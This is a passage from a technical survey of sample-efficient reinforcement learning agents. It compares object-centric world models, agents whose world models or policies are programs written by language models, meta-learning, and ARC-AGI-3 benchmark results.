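The edge network takes two slots and produces a message about how the second affects the first. The node network combines a slot, the action and the sum of that slot's messages to predict the slot's next state. For the ball in Pong, a message from a nearby paddle might indicate a bounce, while one from a distant paddle might have almost no effect. The same edge network is used for every pair of slots, so what the agent learns about one pair can help with others. Each prediction needs a message in both directions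 between every pair, so three slots need six messages and ten slots need 90.

ObjectZero beat several other object-centric agents in two robot tasks, but it did only about as well as EfficientZero V2, which has no slots. Because the two agents share most of their code and settings, this is fairly good evidence that slots alone don't guarantee faster learning.

COMET uses a transformer instead, a network that learns how much each slot should draw on the others. It also scores each slot's relevance to the current decision. Across eight tasks, COMET scored higher on average early in training than the agents it was compared with, including UniZero, the slot-free agent its training method is based on. It did best on simple scenes with one target and several distractors. It had no clear advantage in a shooting game where most objects mattered, and it did only moderately well at lifting a block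 and pushing a cube.

### What objects added to STORM

*Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) introduces OC-STORM, which adds object representations to STORM, a world-model agent that works from pixels. A person marks the important objects in about 6 to 12 frames, so the agent doesn't have to discover them, and a vision network trained on other videos then tracks them. The network represents each object as a list of 2,048 numbers, which the world model uses together with a small picture of the whole screen.

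When Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared their DyMoDreamer agent with earlier ones on Atari 100k, they listed a mean human-normalised score of 126.7% for STORM and 134.8% for OC-STORM. The median, however, was lower with objects, at 43.8% compared with 58.4%. This suggests that objects help a lot in a few games and do harm in a typical one, but the two results came from separate papers with different settings. Zhang, Jelley and colleagues also ran STORM with the same lighter settings as OC-STORM:

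| Agent | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| STORM, original settings | 126.7% | 58.4% |
| STORM, lighter settings | 114.2% | 42.5% |
| OC-STORM, lighter settings | 134.8% | 43.8% |

The median had already dropped to 42.5% without objects, so the settings probably caused the drop. With matched settings, adding objects raised both averages, and OC-STORM scored higher than STORM in 18 of the 26 games, lower in seven and the same in one.

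More than half of the rise in the mean came from one game, Krull, where the score went from 461% to 760%. Without Krull, the mean would have risen from about 100% to 110%. Objects helped mainly in games where the vision network could find them. The mean rose from 147.7% to 186.2% in the 13 games where the network could reliably detect everything important, but only from 80.8% to 83.4% in the other 13.

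The agent's performance also depends on how it represents objects. When Zhang, Jelley and colleagues gave STORM the outlines of objects instead of lists of numbers, its mean fell to 107.2%. The vision network can also confuse identical objects, and the agent still needs the picture because the lists don't describe walls or open space well.

Object representations should help more when the background is complicated. In the modern game Hollow Knight, STORM reproduced the scenery but not the player's character or the boss, a powerful enemy. After 100,000 steps, or about three hours of play, adding object representations to STORM raised the win rate from 5% to 48% against one boss and from 67% to 100% against another. Against a third boss, the win rate fell from 70% to 55%, although the average reward rose. Neither agent beat the hardest boss in that time.

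Agents can also get some of this benefit from less structure. DyMoDreamer, which highlights moving parts of the screen without identifying objects, reached a mean of 156.6% and a median of 71.3% on Atari 100k. DyMoDreamer builds on DreamerV3 and OC-STORM builds on STORM, so DyMoDreamer's lead doesn't show that highlighting movement is better than tracking objects.

### The readable parts

All these agents still use neural networks for much of what they do:

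| Agent | What people can read | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|
| SDRL | The rules, the plan and each skill's success rate | How a skill controls the player |
| Deep agent with a reward machine | The stages of the task and the current stage | The policy within each stage |
| Veronese and colleagues' agent | The rules that guided its training | The policy it ends up with |
| OC-STORM | Which objects it tracks | The numbers for each object, the predictions and the policy |
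| COMET | Which part of the picture each slot covers, and its relevance score | The contents of the slots, the predictions and the policy |

Mohan and colleagues assess interpretability without a formal measure, by asking whether a person could work through part of an agent by hand, or whether that part makes the choice of actions clearer. SDRL's plan passes both tests. It shows that the player returns to the lower right ladder after getting the key because that is the way back to the door. It doesn't explain why the player jumps at a particular moment, though that timing may decide whether the player survives.

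Vakhitov and colleagues say that COMET's relevance scores, which they call causality scores, should be read as learned weights, not as evidence of cause and effect.

### Do the parts keep their meaning?

Labels like "skill for reaching the key" or "slot for the cube" are useful only if they describe what the part does. SDRL checks this for its skills by measuring how often each one succeeds. The policy for going from the lower right ladder to the skull reached a 90% success rate, then fell to zero as training continued. Its label no longer described what it did, but the meta-controller detected the failure and the planner dropped the subtask. SDRL learned ten of the 13 subtasks at some point and used seven in its final plan, all with a 100% success rate. The test checks only whether the player arrives, so a skill can pass even if it takes a strange or risky route.

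During play, nothing tests whether an agent's slots divide the scene correctly. In the block and cube tasks, COMET sometimes put the cube and the background into one slot, and its designers think this is why it did only moderately well. Another object-centric agent did better on these tasks, so some designs seem to cope better with badly divided scenes.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave DyMoDreamer one code for the whole screen and another for moving regions, without telling it how to divide the picture between them. They then had the model draw what each code contributed. In Boxing, the code for moving regions produced the white boxer, which the agent controls. The other code produced the background and the black boxer, even though the black boxer also moves. The codes did specialise, but in this example the division was closer to separating what the agent controls from everything else than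 to separating moving objects from still ones.

For OC-STORM, Zhang, Jelley and colleagues tested what information the numbers for each object contain. They trained a separate network to redraw the Boxing screen from the two boxers' numbers alone, and the boxers appeared in the right positions and poses. This shows that the numbers contain that information, but not that the policy uses it. In another test, they removed the agent's picture of the screen and randomly blanked out objects' numbers. The agent played worse the more often they blanked out the numbers, but it had nothing else to rely on. To find out whether the full agent, which also sees the screen, uses the numbers as intended, researchers could change only the opponent's numbers and see whether the policy reacts as if the opponent had moved.

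## Agents whose models or policies are programs written by a language model

People wrote much of the structure in the agents covered so far, including EMPA's game language, SDRL's rules and the stages of most reward machines. A language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text and code, can now write such structure. Its training text covers keys, doors and gravity, so it also has prior knowledge about how games tend to work. Researchers who take this approach expect agents to learn from little play and to store what they learn in programs that people can read. The language model's weights stay fixed while the agent plays, and only the program changes.

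### The program-writing loop

A code world model is a world model written as an executable program. For the column game, with the cells numbered 0 to 4 from the top, it could look like this:

```python
def step(cell, action):
    cell = cell + 1 if action == "down" else cell - 1
    reward = 1 if cell == 4 else 0
    finished = cell in (0, 4)
    return cell, reward, finished
```

Most agents of this kind obtain their program through the same loop:

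1. The agent acts, often at random to begin with, and records each transition: the state, the action, the next state and the reward.
2. The language model receives some of these records and writes a program that should reproduce them.
3. The agent runs the program on its records. If any predictions are wrong, the language model receives the failures and corrects the code.
4. A planner uses the program to search for actions that lead to a reward. The agent carries them out, and any wrong prediction leads to another correction.

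Suppose the agent has only moved between cells 1, 2 and 3. The language model might write a program in which the reward is always 0. When the agent first enters cell 4 and receives a reward of 1, the program's prediction is wrong, and the language model adds a rule for that reward. The planner can use the new rule immediately from every cell, while the Q-learner needed three episodes to propagate the reward back to earlier cells.

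The language model could instead predict every step itself, but Murphy notes that this is very slow. A program also gives the same result each time it runs, and *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) points out that people can inspect, replay and check it separately from the language model. However, according to *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), repeatedly writing and correcting the program often takes substantial computation. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024), an early work on such programs, predicted that they would lead to "fast, interpretable and sample efficient" agents.

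### WorldCoder

In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) require the program to reproduce every recorded transition and to contain some route from the starting state to a reward. They call the second requirement optimism.

Optimism gives the agent something to try before it has earned any reward. If the goal is "open the door with the key" and the agent has never found the key, the language model may write a program that rewards touching it. When the agent goes to the key and receives no reward, the program no longer fits the records and needs correcting, but the agent has made progress towards opening the door.

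Tang and colleagues proved that an agent whose program always meets both conditions reaches its goal within this many actions:

D × (K + 1)

D is the most steps that the shortest route between any two states can take. K measures how many separate facts the agent may have to learn. It is the size of the largest set of transitions where, for each transition, some possible program fits all the others but gets that one wrong. With D = 30 and K = 9, the limit is 300 actions. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, because one transition can refute a rule that applies to thousands of states. The proof assumes that the world is deterministic, the planner is perfect and at least one program the agent considers is correct.

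In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. WorldCoder, told only to "win the game", had a working program after 50 actions, while deep agents needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. Writing the program used about $15 of language-model calls, and the agent could then play without calling the language model again. The agent couldn't solve levels with five or more boxes because its planner couldn't search far enough.

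Tang and colleagues say that the language model, GPT-4, almost surely knew Sokoban from its training data. This knowledge alone wasn't enough to play well, since an agent that asked a language model for each move solved only 15% of basic levels. The researchers also added teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them, a rule that isn't in the standard game. WorldCoder learned this rule too, although it started from a familiar game.

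WorldCoder also learned tasks in a simulated household after about 20 exploratory steps. Its corrections there are easy to state: the agent can't pick something up while its hands are full or cool food in a closed fridge. Without optimism, WorldCoder never earned a reward on these tasks.

### PoE-World: many small programs

A single program is hard to write when a game has many interacting parts. For the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, WorldCoder wrote a program of fewer than 100 lines in which the player could fly around the map and sometimes fire bullets, which don't exist in the real game.

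Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, divide the model into hundreds of small programs, called experts. One expert might contain the rule that touching a skull kills the player. Another might set the player's horizontal speed to −2 when the player is on a platform and the action is "left". The agent multiplies their predictions:

p(next value) ∝ p₁(next value)^θ₁ × p₂(next value)^θ₂ × …

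Here p₁ is the probability the first expert gives a value, and θ₁ is that expert's weight. An expert whose rule doesn't apply gives every value the same probability, so it doesn't affect the result.

Suppose the speed can be −2, 0 or 2. Expert A gives these values probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and expert B gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If both experts have a weight of 1, −2 and 0 are equally likely. Raising A's weight to 2 squares its probabilities, so the products are 0.064, 0.008 and 0.001, which become 0.88, 0.11 and 0.01 when divided by their sum. The agent chooses the weights that make its recorded play most probable and deletes experts whose weights are very low, so it can remove a faulty expert without rewriting the others.

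The agent started from a recording of fewer than 1,000 frames for each game, which showed how things work but not how to win. It then played at most 3,000 steps. The Pong scores are points won minus points lost in a game to 21:

| Agent | Pong | Pong with three balls and opponents | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma's Revenge, new layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.67 | −20.00 | 0 | 0 |
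| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.00 | −18.66 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder | −17.00 | −19.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World | −12.33 | −13.67 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

The 100 points in Montezuma's Revenge are for the first key. SDRL needed far more play to reach it, but had no recording to learn from. PoE-World's planning succeeded in only five of nine attempts with extra rules that exclude physically impossible scenes, and in two of nine without them. The model predicted the whole next scene correctly about 30% of the time with or without these rules. Piriyakulkij and colleagues think the rules made wrong predictions less harmful to long plans.

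PoE-World lost clearly at Pong, but training PPO in its model before the real game reduced the number of real steps PPO needed to beat random play from a million to 200,000.

Like WorldCoder, PoE-World receives a list of objects instead of pixels. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adapt the object-finding software by hand for each game, so they tested only two.

### TheoryCoder: planning on two levels

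Even with a correct program, planning can take too long. An agent with four actions has 4^30, or about 10^18, possible sequences of 30 moves. *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes TheoryCoder, an agent that builds on EMPA and shortens the search.

TheoryCoder plans with abstract actions and a Python program written by a language model. The abstract actions, such as "move to" or "push a box into a hole", have preconditions and effects, like Geffner's "pick" rule. The program predicts what each key press does. One planner finds a sequence of abstract actions. For each action, a second planner uses the program to search for key presses that produce its effect. The effect of "move to the flag", for example, is that the player and the flag are in the same cell.

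In one Sokoban level, this reduced planning time from 150 seconds to 0.4 seconds. It also helps TheoryCoder explore. When the program can't explain what happened, the agent tries abstract actions whose preconditions already hold and sends any wrong predictions to the language model.

Ahmed and colleagues tested TheoryCoder on the puzzle game Baba Is You, in which the player pushes words around to change the rules. Forming the sentence "rock is flag", for instance, turns rocks into flags. In one level, pushing a rock into goop removes both, and it took the language model four corrections to get this right:

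1. It removed the rock but left the goop.
2. It removed the goop when the player touched it.
3. It made an irrelevant change to the flag.
4. It removed the rock and the goop together.

TheoryCoder solved all 13 levels with seven language-model calls. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model that planned its moves directly, used 39 calls and failed five levels. It still failed four when it received a winning abstract plan and the game's true rules. The comparison counts calls, not environment steps, so it doesn't measure sample efficiency as defined here. TheoryCoder also had the advantage of abstract actions written by people. In Sokoban, these actions included the condition that no other box may get stuck, which is useful strategy.

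The 2026 successor, TheoryCoder-2, has the language model write the abstract actions too, after showing it a few toy examples such as "eat". In *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, TheoryCoder-2 learned to pick up keys and unlock doors in two simple levels, then reused these actions in harder ones. Each harder level then took about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens (the word pieces that language models process), compared with about 45,000 when it started from scratch. Over all 13 tasks, TheoryCoder-2 used 122,000 tokens, compared with 438,000 for WorldCoder.

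The way people described the game still influenced what the agent learned. When open and closed doors had separate names, the language model wrongly assumed that open doors vanished from the list of objects. The problem went away when the researchers described a door as one object that could be closed or locked.

### Learning board and card games from their rules

In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of a game in words and recordings of five matches. Gemini wrote a Python program that lists the legal moves, updates the game and decides who has won. It then tested the program against every recorded transition and corrected it until it passed all the tests or the budget ran out. The agent chose its moves by tree search in this program, with 1,000 simulations per move.

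In card games, the agent also has to consider cards it can't see, so Gemini wrote a second program that guesses the hidden events so far, such as which cards the dealer gave out. To test a guess, the agent replays it in the game program and checks whether it produces what the player saw. This rules out impossible hands, but doesn't ensure that the agent guesses likely hands more often than unlikely ones.

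Lehrach and colleagues used ten games. Players can see everything in tic-tac-toe, Connect Four, backgammon and generalised versions of tic-tac-toe and chess. The other five have hidden information:

| Game | New game? | Correct predictions on unseen transitions | Language-model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | No | 98.3% | 23 |
| Leduc poker | No | 99.8% | 4.4 |
| Gin rummy | No | 74.6% | 500 |
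| Quadranto | Yes | 100% | 6 |
| Hand of war | Yes | 98.1% | 144 |

Their agent played against random moves, against the same kind of search using the game's true code, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing its own moves. It beat Gemini in all five open games and did about as well as the search with the true code. It also beat or matched Gemini in four of the five games with hidden information, all except Hand of war. The gin rummy result is weak evidence about the quality of the program, because Gemini played very weakly and often forfeited by failing to make a valid move in time. The program itself was often wrong about the game's complicated scoring.

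Lehrach and colleagues created four of the ten games themselves, including the generalised versions, so Gemini couldn't have seen their code in training. The results are therefore good evidence that the method doesn't depend on having memorised the game. But the agent received the rules in writing, while EMPA had to discover them by playing. Passing all the tests doesn't guarantee good play, because five recorded games may not include every situation that matters.

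### Code to Control: writing the policy itself

*Code to Control* (Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a policy, without a world model. The policy is a Python program that takes the current list of objects and returns an action. After each episode, the language model receives the program, a record of play and the score, and writes a revised version. It does this for 20 episodes, and the agent keeps the best program.

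The main advantage of a policy program is speed. It chooses an action in 11 microseconds, while WorldCoder takes 46 milliseconds to plan one and a language model takes 1.29 seconds. But as Tang and colleagues note, a policy doesn't adapt to a new goal as easily as a world model does.

In Pong, one revision made a large difference:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Target height for the paddle | ball.y | ball.y + 5 × ball.dy |
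| Distance at which the paddle stays still | 8 pixels | 4 pixels |
| Score | −8 | +18 |

Here ball.y is the ball's distance from the top of the screen, and ball.dy is how far it moves down per step. The old program followed the ball's current position, and in the record of play the paddle repeatedly arrived late. The new program aims for where the ball will be five steps later.

Suppose the ball is at 100 and moving down 4 pixels per step, and the paddle is at 97. The old program keeps the paddle still because the ball is within 8 pixels of it. The new one calculates a target of 100 + 5 × 4 = 120 and moves the paddle down. The revision also halved the tolerance, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement came from predicting the ball's path.

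The instructions also included the idea of prediction from the start, with a warning that "a policy that acts on where things ARE will act too late" and advice to use velocities. The record of play may have helped the language model apply this advice to Pong, but the model didn't have to discover the principle. The objects also have informative names such as "player" and "ball", and Pong is one of the best-known video games. People who played Dubey and colleagues' altered games had much less information to help them.

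### Comparison with PPO

Ahmed and colleagues found the Pong program after seven language-model calls and 25,312 environment steps. They compared Code to Control with PPO on six Atari games:

| PPO's training | Code to Control scored higher | PPO scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 steps | All six games | None |
| 20 million steps | Space Invaders, Asterix, Fishing Derby | Pong, Breakout, Freeway |

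Code to Control used fewer than 60,000 steps on most games. It clearly learns faster than PPO, but PPO is a weak baseline at 100,000 steps. A comparison with BBF and EfficientZero V2 would be a harder test, although those agents have to learn from pixels.

The scoring method also favours Code to Control. Its result for each game is the median, over three 20-episode runs, of each run's best episode score, so a typical episode would score lower. The step count includes only play before the best episode, although identifying that episode required finishing the run.

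Revisions often made the program worse. Of the 360 Atari episodes, 72% scored below the best so far in their run, and 28% scored more than a quarter below the previous episode. If 20 different scores came in random order, about 82% would be below the best so far. The best program appeared early, at a median of the fifth episode. This looks more like making many attempts and keeping the best than like steady improvement, although some revisions, such as the one in Pong, fixed a visible fault.

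In the same experiments, which used Claude Haiku 4.5 as the language model for all the methods, PoE-World scored −17 in Pong, below the −12.33 that its designers had reported. Results for such agents may therefore depend a good deal on the language model and the set-up.

### Changing the physics of Flappy Bird

In Flappy Bird, the player makes a falling bird flap to guide it between pipes. Code to Control used 21,419 steps to write a program that survived the full 20,000-step test, while PPO needed 2 million steps to play about as well. Ahmed and colleagues then changed the game's physics in eight ways and tested the final programs from three runs.

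All three programs still survived the full test with stronger gravity, air resistance, a narrower gap, or gravity that increased partway through. In five other cases, a program failed, so Ahmed and colleagues kept its structure and adjusted only its numbers, such as the height at which the bird should flap. The program then recovered fully in three of those cases and improved in the other two.

Adjusting the numbers could not restore successful play when gravity was reversed, because the program needed a different rule. The published program for the game flaps when the bird is too low and does nothing when it is too high, so that it falls. With gravity reversed, doing nothing sends the bird further up, whatever heights the program treats as too low or too high.

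### Finding the objects

WorldCoder, PoE-World, TheoryCoder and Code to Control all receive objects that other software has already found. *From Watching to Playing* (Tong, Cui and colleagues, 2026) introduces PlaySmith, an agent meant to work without this input. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, labels objects in recorded frames, and a small detector learns to find them. PlaySmith then compares how objects move after different actions to distinguish what the player controls from what moves by itself. The vision-language model uses this evidence to write a world model and a controller.

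Tong and colleagues tested eight vision-language models on eight browser games. On their scale, random play scores 0 and a hand-made controller that can read the game's internal state scores 1. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, averaged 0.71, and the worst averaged 0.22. Flappy Bird was especially hard. Programs from six of the eight models averaged 0.2 game points or less on it, while the hand-made controller averaged 4.

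The programs written by GPT-6.1 Sol played best overall even though their object detection was the least accurate of the eight, so finding objects was not the main difficulty in these simple games. Tong and colleagues think the programs differed more in how well they predicted movement.

### What a reader can see in the programs

The final Pong program is about 20 lines long, and a person can work out what it will do for any game screen. It follows the ball even when the ball is flying towards the opponent. It ignores bounces, so when the ball is about to hit the bottom wall, the paddle aims for a point beyond the wall. A comment in the code describes looking 10 steps ahead, but the code uses 5, so readers can't rely on the language model's explanations.

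Longer programs are harder to follow. PoE-World's model of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines. Each expert is short, but a prediction depends on every expert that applies and their weights, so a person has to run the model to find out what it predicts.

Code to Control has a similar problem with simulated robots, where the policy has to set the force at every joint. For a running robot called HalfCheetah, the language model defined 14 quantities with clear meanings, such as forward speed and body angle. A random search then set 84 weights, which determine how strongly each quantity affects each of the six joints. The robot ran 212 metres in 1,000 steps. A reader can see which quantities have the largest weights, but it is much harder to tell from all 84 how the robot will move.

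## Whether fast learning has to be built in or can itself be learned

EMPA and AXIOM learn quickly because people built assumptions about objects into them. The program-writing agents learn quickly partly because they use a language model already trained on text, which is a form of experience gained before the agent plays the game. If practice on many tasks can teach an agent to learn the next one in a few hundred steps, fast learning doesn't have to be built in by hand. The harder question is whether an agent trained this way still learns quickly when the new task is unlike the ones it practised on.

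### Learning to learn

Meta-learning trains an agent on many tasks so that it learns new ones faster. Training gradually changes the network's weights across tasks. Within a task, the agent can then learn quickly by storing what it finds out in memory, while the weights stay fixed.

Suppose the prize in the column game is at either the top or the bottom, the agent can't see which, and the prize stays in place for ten episodes. After that, the agent gets a new column and its memory is erased. If training rewards the total over all ten episodes, the best strategy is to walk to one end first and, if the prize isn't there, go to the other end in every later episode. The agent needs two steps from the middle cell to find out where the prize is. A network with memory can learn this strategy from thousands of columns, without anyone programming it in.

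Duan, Schulman and colleagues used this design in *RL²* (2016), short for fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning. Their network received each new observation with its last action and reward, and kept its memory from one episode to the next. On simple gambling problems, it learned to balance trying options against using the best one about as well as algorithms people had designed for that purpose.

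Botvinick and colleagues argued in *Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* (2019) that deep reinforcement learning is slow because it changes weights in small steps and starts with weak assumptions. Slow learning over many tasks can supply the missing assumptions. In 2023 DeepMind's adaptive agent, AdA, trained this way on a vast number of generated tasks in a simulated 3D world. It then solved many new tasks within minutes, about as fast as people. But the new tasks were set in the same simulated world, so the results show less about how it would do elsewhere.

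Language models can also learn from their input without any change to their weights. The reasoning models that Botos and colleagues compared with people worked out each game's rules this way, from the record of play so far.

### When the practice pays off

Suppose an agent first practises for P steps and then needs t steps for each new task, while an agent that starts from scratch needs s steps for each. Over n tasks, the totals are equal when

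P + n × t = n × s, so n = P / (s − t)

With P = 10^9, s = 10^7 and t = 10^3, the two agents have used the same total number of steps after about 100 tasks. The practised agent's total is about 100 times the other's after one task and about 1/99 of it after 10,000.

This assumes that the practice helps with every new task. Suppose it helps only with a fraction f of them, and on the rest the agent wastes t steps and then has to start from scratch. The break-even point becomes

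n = P / (f × s − t)

With these numbers, the practice takes about 200 tasks to produce a net saving if f is one half. If it helps with fewer than one task in 10,000, it never does.

Total steps aren't always what matters. A robot's owner may prefer running a billion steps in simulation to running a thousand more on the real robot. For a large language model, P can't be measured in environment steps, because most of the model's experience is text. The same training also serves for translation, programming and everything else the model does.

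### ARC-AGI-3

A good test of whether an agent has learned to learn fast needs tasks that the agent hasn't practised. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small games that an in-house studio built for this purpose. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours and can use up to five keys, an undo key and clicks on cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. In one game, the player has to carry a symbol to a matching object and transform it on the way (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-3 Preview*, 2025).

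The designers restricted the games to ideas they expect every person to have: lasting objects, simple geometry, basic physics and the notion that some things pursue goals. They excluded letters, numbers and pictures of keys or flowers. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified only if at least two finished it on their first attempt. The claim that "Humans can solve 100% of the games" therefore doesn't mean that every person can solve every game.

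The score for a completed level depends on the agent's number of actions, a, and a human baseline, h, which is roughly the median among the people who completed it:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

If people need 20 actions, an agent that needs 40 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 4%. Official runs stop at five times the human baseline, so an agent that learns more slowly than that scores nothing. Later levels count for more, with the sixth weighted six times as heavily as the first. An agent that completes only the first four levels of a six-level game, at human speed, scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 21, or 48%.

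ARC Prize got part of this scoring idea from the EMPA study. The score counts steps taken on the task, but not thinking time, computation or prior experience.

An agent that starts with very little prior knowledge does badly on this measure. StochasticGoose, a small convolutional network that learned during play which actions change the picture, won a 2025 contest on early versions of the games. It scored 12.58% and used 255,964 actions to complete 18 levels. In one game, it made nearly 350 clicks that had no effect before it began to learn what was clickable.

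### From below 1% to 100%

Of the 135 games, 25 are public. Another 55 are "semi-private", which means that ARC Prize uses them to test commercial models without publishing them. The last 55 are reserved for competitions. These are scores on the semi-private games:

| Model | Listed in 2026 | Only visible notes carried forward | Hidden reasoning state kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
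| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | – | 100.0% |

*Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) lists the November scores. In the "notes" setting, the model carries only its reply after each action into the next turn. In the other setting, it also keeps its private reasoning, in a form only its provider can read.

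*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The run kept the model's reasoning state and scored 98.6%. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people even after it could solve the games.

The 99.9% run saved actions but was expensive. It cost $18,817, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize had paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game. By November, GPT-6.2 Sol had scored 97.4% for about $27 per game.

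Systems that run without a commercial model have also improved. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the research group Tufa Labs won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%. All the winning entries are open source and can run offline.

### The gap between notes and hidden reasoning

The 62.7% and 99.9% runs used different amounts of reasoning, so the difference between them doesn't isolate the effect of making an agent write its knowledge where people can read it. At the "max" setting, the two scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. At "high" they are 54.8% and 99.9%, and at "low" they are 17.5% and 98.0%, so the gap ranges from 36 to more than 80 points for a single model.

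More importantly, the second setting makes two changes at once. It keeps the reasoning state and uses compaction, which condenses old parts of a long conversation so that the model can continue. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had promoted both changes together after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result in July. According to The Decoder, the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after every action, and ARC Prize defended this as a way to give all providers the same conditions.

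The model also reasons privately before each action in both settings. In the notes-only setting, that reasoning stays private, and the model retains only what it wrote down. A person with a poor memory and a small notebook would also play worse, because of what they forgot rather than because the notebook is readable.

A clean test would keep all of the reasoning in both conditions and vary only whether people could read it. Botos and colleagues ran the readable condition, copying each model's written reasoning into the conversation, where the model and the researchers could read it later. They had no matching condition with hidden reasoning, and they used different games.

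### What Astra wrote down

Astra's notes resemble the explicit models in the agents that people designed. In a game with extending mechanisms, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours. In another, it recorded the player's state as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means it was carrying nothing. Other notes recorded rules and the coordinates of buttons. ARC Prize describes the notes as a shorthand that Astra made up as it went along.

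In the notes-only setting, anything Astra still knew from earlier turns had to be in these notes or visible on the screen. When the hidden state is kept, the model can also rely on information it never wrote down.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a setup that lets a model search a complete log of its play and run code. Astra built separate tools for each game. In a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another for moving patrols. A fourth program compared its predictions with what happened, much as in the program-writing loop. The human testers had no code or scratch paper, so ARC Prize treats these results as the performance of the model and its tools together.

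### OPINE-World: choosing what to test

Other researchers tell the model to build such structure. In Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), *OPINE-World*, a language model keeps notes in ordinary language about what might be true and a Python program for what it can already predict. The agent also counts what happened when it tried each action on each type of object, and uses the counts to decide what to try next:

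priority = 1 − (times the most common result occurred) / (1 + number of tries)

An untried action has a priority of 1. If the agent has clicked red tiles nine times and they always turned blue, the priority is 1 − 9/10 = 0.1. If they turned blue five times and stayed red four times, the priority is 1 − 5/10 = 0.5. The games involve no chance, so a mixed result means the agent has missed a condition, such as the colour of an adjacent tile.

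On the 25 public games, OPINE-World scored 78.4% with Claude Opus 4.8 and 84.3% with GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 alone scored 4.8% on these games, according to Lehmann and colleagues, so OPINE-World raised its score by 73.6 percentage points. Courtis and colleagues give 1.5% as the score of Opus 4.8 alone, but this matches its result on the semi-private games.

Without the counts, the score with Opus 4.8 fell from 78.4% to 58.2%. Courtis and colleagues examined nine games in which the two versions completed different numbers of levels. The full agent discovered 920 distinct effects and the reduced one 449, but both put nearly all the effects they saw into their programs. The reduced agent could therefore model what it saw, but it didn't see enough because it kept repeating the same sequences of actions. EMPA had a similar weakness when its designers removed its exploration method.

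### Tycho: when a model is worth building

Tycho's language model can write a program for each game, but it doesn't have to. In July 2026, Lehmann and colleagues compared four arrangements on the public games, all using Claude Opus 4.8:

| Who writes the world model | Score | Correct predictions of the next screen |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 79.1% | – |
| The player | 85.4% | 13.9% |
| A helper, when the player asks | 88.5% | 16.2% |
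| A helper, automatically after errors | 83.1% | 88.1% |

The last column covers only cases in which the program ran and made a prediction. Automatic repair produced by far the most accurate models but not the best score. Each arrangement was run once, so the order of the three that used models could be due to chance. Still, the result counts against the expectation that better predictions lead directly to better play.

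One game shows that an agent can predict moves accurately without knowing the goal. The helper wrote a simulator for moving blocks with a gripper, and it reproduced the observed moves exactly. But the agent had never finished a level, so it hadn't seen what the goal was. It treated pictures at the edge of the screen as possible goals, planned long routes to each and carried them out. After 314 actions it had completed no levels, whereas the version with automatic repair completed all eight.

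Lehmann and colleagues repeated the comparison in November with four newer models and three runs of each arrangement. Every combination now averaged at least 98.6%, including those without a world model, and they differed only in the number of actions they took. The two GPT-6.2 models used about 5% fewer when they could ask the helper for a program. The two Claude models almost never built one unless the setup forced them to. When forced, they used 6% to 14% fewer actions but cost about three times as much.

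In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models...?*, Rodionov (2026) tested more directly whether the program helps by comparing four agents. The first kept only a written description of the game, and the second also had to maintain an executable model. The third was prompted to simplify its model, and the fourth also had to check its model against all recorded play.

With GPT-5.5, the agent with only a description beat the one that also had to maintain a program. The agent with checking came first in all four settings of the main study, sometimes narrowly, but used far more resources. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting, the agent with only a description completed every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. Agents can therefore learn these games quickly without being required to maintain a program, though every agent in the study was still free to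 write small ones.

These studies used the public games, which are easier than the others and which anyone can tune an agent to. The high scores are reliable evidence of how versions of one agent compare, but weaker evidence of how it would do on a new game.

### When hand-made help hurts

Tufa Labs also won the competition's first milestone prize, in June, with an agent called The Duck. It uses a small open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, which plays by writing and running Python. ARC Prize reports that the team found their handmade tools made the model perform worse, and that letting it improvise worked better. The team credited their gains to better base models and to giving the model the screen as an image.

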